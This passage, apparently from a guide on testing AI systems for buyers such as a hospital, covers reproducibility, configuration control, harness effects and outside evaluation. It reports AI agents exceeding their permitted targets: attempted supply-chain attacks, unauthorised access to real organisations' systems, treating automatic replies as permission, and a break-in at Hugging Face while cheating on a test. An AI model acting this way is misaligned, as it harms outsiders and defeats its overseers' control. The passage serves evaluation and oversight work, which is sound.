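The agents had tuned their programs on flights from 2006, the same year as the million hidden flights. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka later tried the programs on flights from 2007. The average improvement over the starting program fell by about two thirds, from 0.0280 to 0.0092. The starting program itself did slightly better on the 2007 flights, so they were not simply harder to predict. Scoring more runs on the 2006 flights would have measured the original gain more precisely, but it would not have shown that most of the gain disappeared on flights from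 another year.

The study covers only one task, and the sizes of these effects will differ elsewhere. The models ran on outside companies' servers, where the software, load and routing of requests could change at any time. The measured variation includes the effects of any such changes, as it would for most customers.

### What another team needs

Before the hospital tries to reproduce the developers' result, it needs to know how much that result varies between runs. Suppose the hospital runs the same 300 messages and finds two misses. With the ten unreliable messages described above, two or more misses would occur in 26% of runs, so this result would not contradict the developers' finding of no misses. If the developers had run the test ten times and never seen a miss, the hospital's two misses would suggest that something about the test or the assistant had changed.

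The other team also needs a full account of the method. For the hospital, that would include:

- the messages and their labels, or access to them under a confidentiality agreement
- the assistant's prompt, temperature, tools and time limits, along with the version records covered in the next section
- the grader's version, instructions and scoring rules
- the number of runs, and what the developers did with runs that failed
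- the assistant's saved outputs and the grader's verdict on each.

Small omissions from this list can matter. Zhou and colleagues started with 100 problems but dropped one from the analysis because a provider had returned no response to five requests. Dropping it changed individual models' pass rates by up to 0.72 percentage points, and another team could not have matched the figures without knowing about the exclusion. If evaluators refine a test as they go, the International Network advises them to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

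The choice of grader can matter more. Podivilov and colleagues had two AI models judge the same pairs of agent records, each pair comparing an agent built on one of the models with an agent built on the other. The judges picked different winners in 23% of comparisons. In 18% of comparisons, each judge preferred the agent built on its own model family, and in 5% each preferred the other's. Both judges still favoured the same agent on average. A team that repeated a test with a different grader could therefore find the same overall winner but disagree about many individual cases. If the outputs were saved, the team could check whether a disagreement came from the grader or from the agent.

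### Safety claims that others can't check

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to be reproducible, as the International Network notes in its guide. Yet *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most consequential safety claims are often the least reproducible. Researchers usually release the code, model and fixed test set behind a standard image-recognition result, but a developer who says that a model refuses 94% of harmful requests may give only the percentage. When developers report that outside experts found a model gave no dangerous help with weapons, they almost never publish the test protocol or the threshold for "dangerous".

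This ranking is the judgement of four Oxford researchers, who did not try to rerun the tests. They do cite a 2025 transparency index in which leading developers averaged 40 out of 100, and none adequately disclosed the overlap between its training and test data. Vishwarupe and colleagues also discuss Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, which they chose because Anthropic had been unusually open about it. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two outside bodies published their own evaluations. But Anthropic had redacted key parts of the risk assessment, and other researchers could not reproduce the results behind its safety claims.

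There are good reasons to withhold some details. A complete set of prompts for testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon could help someone trying to make one. Software that tests a model's ability to attack computer networks might also be used to attack them. Publishing test cases can also contaminate later tests.

Vishwarupe and colleagues accept these reasons but don't think they justify the same confidence in a claim that nobody else can check. They propose three levels of disclosure for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference:

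1. If release is safe, the researchers publish everything another team needs to rerun the test, and the claim gets full weight.
2. If release is dangerous, a small panel or approved auditors examine the material in confidence, and the claim gets strong but qualified weight.
3. If even confidential review is impossible, the researchers can describe their result but can't use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or safe to release.

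Confidential review is already used in medical ethics and for newly discovered software flaws. It would be harder to organise for AI tests, because few reviewers are qualified and some of them have ties to the developers. The proposal would exclude reviewers who had worked with a developer in the past five years, and would begin with no more than five papers per conference. Reading the prompts and scores is also a weaker check than running the test again.

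A bigger limitation is that developers could avoid the rules by publishing safety claims in their own system cards. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies value the credibility of peer review, but a company that only needs to announce a release may not. Buyers can still apply the third rule without a conference. If the developers won't show their messages and grading to the hospital or an independent reviewer, the hospital can note the report of zero misses but shouldn't count it as a reason to rely on the assistant.

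## Tie the result to the exact system that was tested

Even if the developers shared all their test messages and grading, the hospital might learn little about the assistant it now uses. The developers ran their test in March. In May, the supplier of the underlying language model released a new version, which the developers adopted before the hospital installed the assistant in June. The product's name stayed the same, and the brochure still lists the March result of no misses in 300 urgent messages, although the hospital has never used the configuration that produced it.

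The old test can't show whether the update improved the assistant or made it faster but worse at handling dictated messages.

### Configuration control

Engineers deal with this problem through *configuration control*. They identify every part that affects a system's behaviour, record its version, require approval for changes, and work out which test results each change puts in doubt. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a framework for UK public bodies, tells teams to retest a model whenever its data, version or surrounding software changes. It adds that teams without version control can't reproduce faults, audit changes or track quality over time.

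The record has to cover the test as well as the system, because a change to either can move the score:

| Part | What to record | A change that could alter the hospital's result |
|---|---|---|
| *System* | | |
| Model | The dated snapshot (one fixed version) and the company that runs it | The same product name starts to refer to a newer snapshot |
| Prompts | The full text, including standing instructions | Someone adds "avoid unnecessary alarms" |
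| Tools | Each tool's version and permissions | The assistant gains access to appointment records |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, and limits on time, tokens and attempts | A shorter time limit cuts off long messages |
| Safeguards | Each filter, rule or human check, and whether it was on | A keyword filter runs in the test but not at the hospital |
| Retrieval data | The documents the system consults, with their dates | New triage rules replace the old ones |
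| Harness | The software version and how it manages context | The software starts to shorten long messages |
| *Test* | | |
| Test cases | The messages, labels and exclusions | Clinicians relabel a template |
| Grader | Its version, instructions and scoring rules | A supplier updates the model behind the AI grader |
| Environment | Servers, accounts, simulated parts and automatic replies | The test account holds no other patient records |
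| Network access | What the system could reach, and how testers checked | The assistant can look up published answers |

Some of these seemingly minor entries can affect test results. The UK's AISI found that raising an agent's compute limit changes its measured capability and how fast leading models seem to improve.

Testers can record the version of a file with a *hash*, a short code that software computes from the file's contents. Any edit changes the hash. If the developers sent the hospital the hash of their prompt every month, the hospital could check whether the prompt had changed without reading it, as long as the developers hashed the file they actually used.

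A record doesn't prevent changes, so someone also needs the authority to approve them. The hospital's contract could require the developers to announce each change and keep the tested version running until the hospital accepts the new one. The developers may be unable to promise this if their supplier retires old models on its own schedule.

### One model on two harnesses

The harness greatly affected one model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules for itself. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's new flagship model on the same day, 62.7% on one harness and 99.9% on another.

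The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses *compaction*, which condenses a long conversation so the model can keep using its earlier work.

The two headline scores also came from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. ARC Prize's full results allow a fairer comparison:

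| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the harness added 35.9 points at maximum effort and 80.5 at low effort. Changing the effort setting moved the score by up to 45 points on the Standard harness but only about 3 on the other harness. Testers therefore can't measure the effect of each setting separately and add the results, because one setting can determine how much another matters.

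OpenAI had made a similar discovery with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. It also dropped the oldest messages once a conversation grew past 175,000 characters, so the model repeatedly lost what it had learned about a game. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while Sol produced about a sixth as much output.

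OpenAI recommends that anyone comparing models use the settings in its own products. OpenAI benefits from the higher scores, but the advice makes sense for a buyer whose product will use those settings. ARC Prize keeps both harnesses because the Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same simple conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it. A company that builds its own software around Astra without those features may get results closer to the lower score.

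Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026), many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now distinguishes results by harness.

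### Tested and released versions

Published tests sometimes use a model that customers can't get. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on Chatbot Arena, where it ranked second. Meta had tuned that version to appeal to human voters and released a different one for download. LMArena acknowledged that Meta should have made this clearer, and the released version ranked far lower once LMArena added it. This problem is separate from that of the 27 private variants described earlier. Retesting the experimental version on fresh votes would have corrected for selecting a variant that scored well by luck, but the new score still wouldn't have applied to the released model.

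Outside testers often have to test an unreleased version, because their findings would otherwise come too late to affect the release. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). If a developer keeps training a model after such a test, the report should state what changed. Matching snapshot names would show that the model itself stayed the same, but its prompts and filters could still differ.

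A customer may not notice when a hosted model, which runs on another company's servers, changes. The company can point an existing name to a new snapshot. Several companies may also host the same public model with different software, or in a compressed form that costs less to run. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 hosted versions of Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had released, and found that 11 gave detectably different outputs. The services have changed since then, so the study doesn't show how common such differences are now.

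### Tests with the safeguards switched off

Testers may switch off a model's classifiers, or safety filters, to see what it would do without them. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) did this for AISI in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that its target relies on, so it can harm people who have nothing to do with the target.

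Souly and colleagues gave the models simulated cybersecurity exercises with a stated set of permitted targets. Earlier attempts at each exercise had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated every tool and website, so the tested models could not reach any real systems. The team ran each of 100 scenarios five times. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside software project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did, though it faced fewer scenarios.

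This is good evidence that the model will sometimes attack outsiders when nothing stops it. It isn't an estimate of how often the product does so. In the product,

rate of completed attacks = rate of attempts × share of attempts that the safeguards fail to stop.

If the model attempted an attack in 29% of cases and the safeguards stopped 99% of attempts, an attack would get past them in 0.29% of cases, compared with 5.8% if they stopped only 80%. Souly and colleagues think the safeguards would probably have blocked much of the behaviour, but they did not run the test with the safeguards on.

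The 29% isn't the rate of attempts in ordinary use either. The instructions for writing the scenarios included guidance on what was likely to provoke the behaviour, and most customers' tasks look nothing like these exercises. Souly and colleagues also believe the model may have behaved worse in some runs because it recognised the simulation. But some runs reached their limit while the model was still trying to create a false identity, so longer runs might have produced more attacks.

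Small details of the prompt and harness also had large effects. In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most violations in early testing, Astra acted against forbidden targets in 26 of 50 runs. Adding one sentence, "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", cut this to 4 of 49. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked permission for a specific action in 82% of runs. The harness always sent an automatic reply telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs. The rate could be very different in a product where a person answers these requests.

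OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order. When it announced GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when it faced a difficult or impossible task, compared with 0% for Astra. OpenAI also reported in Astra's system card that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

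These results don't necessarily contradict AISI's, because the tests used different scenarios and counted different things. Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness. A weaker model that gets stuck creating an account never reaches the final stage, so part of the gap between 6% and 29% may reflect Astra's greater ability. To find out why the rankings differ, researchers would have to run both models on both tests with the same safeguards, prompts and limits.

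Results from tests run without safeguards can still support some claims about a product. If a model can't do something dangerous when testers have removed the filters and tried hard to help it, adding filters is unlikely to make it more capable.

The same problem can arise at the hospital in a less dramatic form. Suppose the assistant comes with a keyword filter that flags certain phrases whatever the model decides. The model alone misses 2% of urgent messages, and the filter catches six in ten of those, so together they miss 0.8%, or about 117 messages a year. If the hospital's IT staff turn the filter off because it causes too many false alarms, the assistant will miss about 292 a year. Either rate could be an accurate test result, so the report has to state whether the filter was on.

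### The environment as part of the configuration

Testers can also be wrong about the test environment. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in July the company found six runs in which Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

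Anthropic had told the models in its prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The models did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that supplied the environment. Neither company knew until the review, although the earliest incidents dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed either.

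The false description makes the models' behaviour hard to interpret. Much of the time, they treated real systems as part of the exercise, as the prompt had led them to expect. Anthropic considers the incidents more a failure of the harness and operations than of alignment. That view favours Anthropic, and its own account includes a model that recognised a real company's systems and continued anyway. Still, nobody can tell from these runs how the models would have behaved with an accurate prompt.

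Reading a sample of the records would probably not have revealed the problem. It occurred in six of 141,006 runs, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them. Checking every network connection before the tests began would have been easier, and Anthropic lists this among the measures that could have helped. The models were running without the usual safeguards, which Anthropic believes would have blocked the behaviour.

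AISI also had an incident that month, but it had deliberately allowed internet access to bring the agents' conditions closer to a human attacker's. It had also switched off the developers' classifiers. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and some systems that were off limits. AISI still identified 19 events in which agents went outside the exercise, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most severe, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people, according to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The internet access made the test more realistic than usual, but it was less realistic in another respect because, as AISI points out, the public can't use the models under that combination of conditions.

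An error in the test environment may narrow a result without making it worthless. AISI reported in December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra and a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of a well-defended simulated company network called Zero Energy. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the newer model succeeded in all 12 runs and the older in all 11 that ran to completion. But a setup error had given the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. AISI now describes the test as starting from "assumed compromise", meaning the attacker is already partly inside.

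The runs still support a claim about what the models can do from that position, but they don't show that the models could have got in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting points in the next version. Other test conditions limit the claim further. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network had no human defenders, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons. The models' own safeguards were also off. A UK cyber-security official quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* warned against taking the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

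The hospital can check its own environment by sending a few messages with known content and reading what the model receives. For example, the patient portal may cut off long messages after 2,000 characters, which the developers' test server might never have done.

### After the update

Suppose the hospital had carried out the checks in the earlier sections on the old version and then learned about the new model. To decide which results to keep, it can check which parts of the configuration each result depends on and whether any of those parts changed. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposal that nobody has yet validated, works on the same principle.

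| Result | Does it depend on the model? | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' labels for the messages | No | Keep |
| Share of urgent messages that are dictated or translated | No | Keep until patients' habits change |
| Share of planted misses that the AI grader catches | Partly, since the new model may word its notes differently | Rerun on a sample of new notes |
| Flags appear on the right record within ten minutes | Partly, since the new model may be slower | Rerun the timing, keep the record matching |
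| Check for memorised templates | Yes, since the new model has different training data | Lapses |
| Miss rate and false-alarm rate | Yes | Lapse |
| Variation between runs | Yes | Lapses |
| Comparison of the test account with the patient portal | Yes | Lapses |

A lapsed result can't support a claim about the new version, but it is still true of the old one, and the hospital could use it again if it went back to that version.

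The most important results no longer apply to the new version, but they are fairly easy to replace because the labels remain valid. If the hospital had collected 1,200 labelled messages in a silent trial, the new version could process them all in 20 minutes at one message a second. The hospital would first need to confirm that the supplier hadn't kept those messages and trained the new model on them.

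The hospital could then compare the two versions message by message. Suppose the new version misses eight urgent messages that the old one flagged, and flags two that the old one missed. A split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time if the versions were equally good, so it is only weak evidence that the update made the system worse. But if all eight were dictated messages, the hospital would know to test more dictated messages next.

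The developers might offer to rerun only their original 300 messages. If the update had raised the miss rate from 0.1% to 1%, a rerun of 300 independent messages would have a 95% chance of including at least one miss. If the rate had risen to 0.3%, the chance would be only 59%. Even if the rate had stayed at 0.1%, the chance would be 26%. The rerun could reveal a serious fault, but a clean result wouldn't show that the update was harmless.

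The developers also can't add the new passes to the old ones. Suppose the old version had passed 2,995 independent tests and the new one had passed 300. Together they would give a bound of about 0.09%, but only if the update didn't change the miss rate, and the hospital is trying to find out whether it did. The new version's own results give a bound of 0.99%.

Other changes put different results in doubt. If the hospital adopted new triage rules without changing the model, the clinicians' labels might be wrong. Every miss rate based on those labels would then need recalculating, but the timing results would be unaffected.

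### Expiry dates and full retests

This kind of analysis works only if the hospital knows that something changed and has listed what each result depends on. An expiry date gives some protection if the hospital misses a change or its list is incomplete. The hospital's claim covers the next six months, so six months is a natural limit for the evidence too. The date is partly arbitrary, since a result doesn't become false overnight, but without one the hospital might rely on the March test for years.

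Between full tests, the hospital could send the same 50 borderline messages to the assistant every morning. If an unannounced change altered the assistant's decision on 5% of such messages, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of the 50 would get a different decision. The hospital would first need to know how many decisions vary from day to day when the system hasn't changed.

Small changes can also add up. If each monthly update raised the miss rate by a tenth, a test of 300 messages would not detect any single increase. After 12 updates, the rate would have more than tripled, and an assistant that began by missing 15 urgent messages a year would be missing about 46. To detect this, the hospital has to test the current version against the original claim, not only against the previous version.

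A full retest costs more than a partial one, and reusing the private messages makes them less useful as a test. A full retest is still the better choice after a new model, after several changes at once, or when the developers can't say what they changed. Simultaneous changes are a problem because their effects can depend on each other. In the ARC-AGI-3 results, for example, the effect of reasoning effort depended heavily on the harness. If the supplier withdraws the old model before the new version has passed, the hospital will have no tested assistant, and staff will have to read every message themselves until the new version passes.

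## Establish who tested, with what access and what freedom to report

Suppose the developers rerun their test on the version the hospital now uses, and again report no misses. The same people would have written the messages, labelled them, chosen the grader and reported the result, and their company would lose a sale if the result were bad. They may be honest, but the hospital couldn't tell whether the assistant missed nothing or the team overlooked, excused or left out its misses.

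*Independence of testers* means that the people who test a system are separate from those who build it or profit from it. A tester can be independent in one respect and not in another.

### Method, management and money

Engineers usually distinguish three kinds of independence. The distinction comes from IEEE 1012, a standard for checking systems and software that includes an annex on independent verification and validation (IEEE, 2012).

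- *Technical independence* means that the testers didn't help build the system and form their own view of the problem. It guards against shared blind spots. If the developers never thought about patients who play down their symptoms, they probably left them out of both the assistant's prompt and the 60 templates.
- *Managerial independence* means that the testers decide what to test and how, and can report what they find without the developers' permission. It guards against selective testing and reporting.
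- *Financial independence* means that the developers don't control the testers' budget. It guards against pressure to pass. A tester who hopes for another contract has a reason to accept a flag that arrives after eleven minutes.

Selective reporting can greatly weaken the evidence from a favourable result. Suppose half of all message sorters have a serious fault, and an outside test detects it 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After one favourable report, the chance of a fault falls from 50% to about 17%. But if the developers hired three testers and picked one favourable report to release, the chance is about 33%. If all three were free to report and none found a fault, the chance is below 1%, assuming their errors are unrelated.

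In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs.

Evaluators of leading AI models vary in their financial independence. Anthropic named Accenture as its first *embedded evaluator*, one that works inside the company. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

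METR, a non-profit evaluator, accepts no payment for its assessments, but its *Featured Research* page acknowledges free model access and usage credits from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. METR therefore still depends on these companies somewhat, because a company that disliked a report could refuse access next time.

### When two results count as one

Independence removes some reasons to doubt a result, but the earlier checks still apply. An outside team might still mislabel messages or test an old version of the assistant.

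A second test is most useful if it goes wrong for different reasons from the first. Suppose each of two tests has a 10% chance of missing a serious fault. If the reasons are unrelated, both will miss it 1% of the time. But suppose the tests share a grader, and there is an 8% chance that the fault is of a kind this grader can't recognise. Both tests will then miss it about 8% of the time, so the second adds very little.

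Shared test data cause the same problem. If another hospital reran the developers' 300 messages and found no misses, that would help rule out a false report but provide no evidence about other messages. Two teams that depend on the same company for funding may also both avoid the questions it would least like them to ask.

### What outside evaluators receive

An evaluator with no conflicts of interest can still see too little of a system to find its faults. According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), outside evaluators get inconsistent access to models, limited information that they often can't verify, and only days to work. Apollo Research and the UK's AISI, for example, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

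Each limit can cause evaluators to miss something:

- *Access to the model.* If evaluators can use only the commercial product, its safeguards may hide what the model can do. If they can't read its written reasoning, they may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.
- *Information.* Evaluators who haven't seen the company's own results and methods can't easily identify what the company failed to test.
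- *Time.* Evaluators need time to design tests for the particular model, fix faults in them and run them again.

Evaluators are less likely to miss rare behavior when they have more time. In an invented example, each run of a task takes 12 hours and the company allows ten runs at once, so the evaluators can complete 100 runs in five days. If the model does something dangerous in 1% of runs, there is a 37% chance that they never see it. In four weeks they could complete 560 runs, and the chance would fall to 0.4%.

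More access can also prevent false alarms, because evaluators can rerun a surprising result and learn more about how it arose. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access and match them to the terms in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires "appropriate" access but doesn't specify it in practical terms:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable | Matching term in the code |
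|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: evaluators send inputs and read outputs | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low risk of large-scale harm | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box: they also see some internals, such as the probabilities of possible words | Substantial | A significant increase in capabilities | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box: they can examine all the internals and train the model further | Comprehensive | A step change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the result | "More innovative" processes |

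The matching is the researchers' own interpretation, and they expect the standards to change.

A shortage of time can limit an investigation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated the attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they initially had two days on site and eventually got six.

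The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigators could check a particular finding against the records, but it was much harder to know what the agents had overlooked.

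### Levels of assurance

Readers need a way to distinguish a brief outside test from a thorough audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checking of a whole company. At higher levels, the auditors take less on trust:

| Level | Basis for the conclusions | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of the information comes from the company, and the conclusions mainly concern a particular system | The best current practice, and the recommended starting point for leading models generally |
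| AAL-2 | Auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
| AAL-3 | Auditors make fewer assumptions and examine a wider range of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors have enough evidence to rule out deception by the company on anything that matters to the conclusions | Not yet feasible |

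Even the best current audit therefore can't rule out that the company deliberately misled its auditors. The audit is still useful because it can find honest mistakes, which may be more common than deception, and because a company that wants to hide something has to mislead people who are looking for it.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company's hardware, security and decision-making as well as its models. A model can cause harm inside the company before any customer uses it, which a test of the released product would not reveal. They also want audit findings to expire when their assumptions no longer hold, much as the hospital's miss rate stopped being valid after the update.

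Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already assess AI companies and could benefit from a larger market for audits. The scale is still useful to a buyer because it requires auditors to state how much they took on trust.

### Reporting what the evidence was

Evaluators with deep access may be unable to show readers the evidence they saw. METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR received data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

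Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so another team with the same access might have reached a different estimate.

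Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. That is a serious reason to withhold evidence, but withholding it means the public has to trust METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal.

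Redactions don't always matter this much. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers who know how much redactions affected each report can weigh the two differently.

Even with redactions, an outside reviewer can reveal something that the developer's own report leaves out. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had less than doubled the pace of its research, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In the private version that METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a factor of two and considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. The public statement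 may have been true, but it concealed how close the estimate was to the threshold.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that the February edition of the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

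### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators much deeper access. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged "employee-like access" to internal systems. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted evaluators to be free to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI agreed that they should have editorial independence.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight* cites two unnamed people familiar with the negotiations, who said that as of 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publication. They said Anthropic's position seemed to have changed with some evaluators by 8 October. Anthropic disputed that description of its discussions as a whole. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports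 from new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

In November, OpenAI announced its first four embedded evaluators in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks and terms differ considerably:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions | Six staff for four months, and two public reports |
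| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |

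This is less access than an employee has. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access isn't comparable. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant further requests. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees.

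Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four evaluators is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed argued that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants to.

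OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can also ask to speak to employees OpenAI hasn't approved in advance.

Some of the terms do protect the evaluators. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. It can publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, and it will give its unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its limits publicly as essential. If OpenAI refuses an evaluator access to something, readers should at least learn of the refusal.

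### The case for developers' own tests

Developers know their own systems better than anyone else. They can test a system during training, repair a fault the same day and test it again. An outside team may spend much of a six-day visit learning how to find the right records. Developers can also run tests that would be dangerous or expensive to hand over to outsiders, such as tests of a model without its safeguards.

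Giving outsiders access has risks. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator could leak trade secrets or ways to bypass a model's filters, and could work out parts of a model's design from the probabilities it gives to words. A malicious evaluator could use a model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Companies also need staff to supervise evaluators, and those staff may already be busy with safety work.

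AI companies therefore tend to present outside assessment as an addition to their own tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes it as a way to confirm safety claims or add evidence for them, and to protect against blind spots. A company can also expand both kinds of testing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a broader set of evaluations and worked with outside testers in varied ways.

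These are good reasons for developers to test, but not for outsiders to rely on developers' tests alone. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of the security risks with temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements, records of what evaluators do, and software that lets them study a model without copying it. Brundage and colleagues consider legitimate secrecy a reason for audits, because if the public can't see the evidence, someone without a stake in the result should see it on the public's behalf, as financial auditors do.

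It is harder to say whether outside assessment should be compulsory. A voluntary system lets companies and evaluators try different methods while standards are still unsettled. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise, and a law that suddenly required hundreds of audits might make that more likely, because there are few qualified auditors. But if audits are voluntary, the company with the most to hide can refuse one or choose a narrow one. A law could begin with the few companies that build the most capable models, where the potential harm is greatest.

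### Rules and pledges

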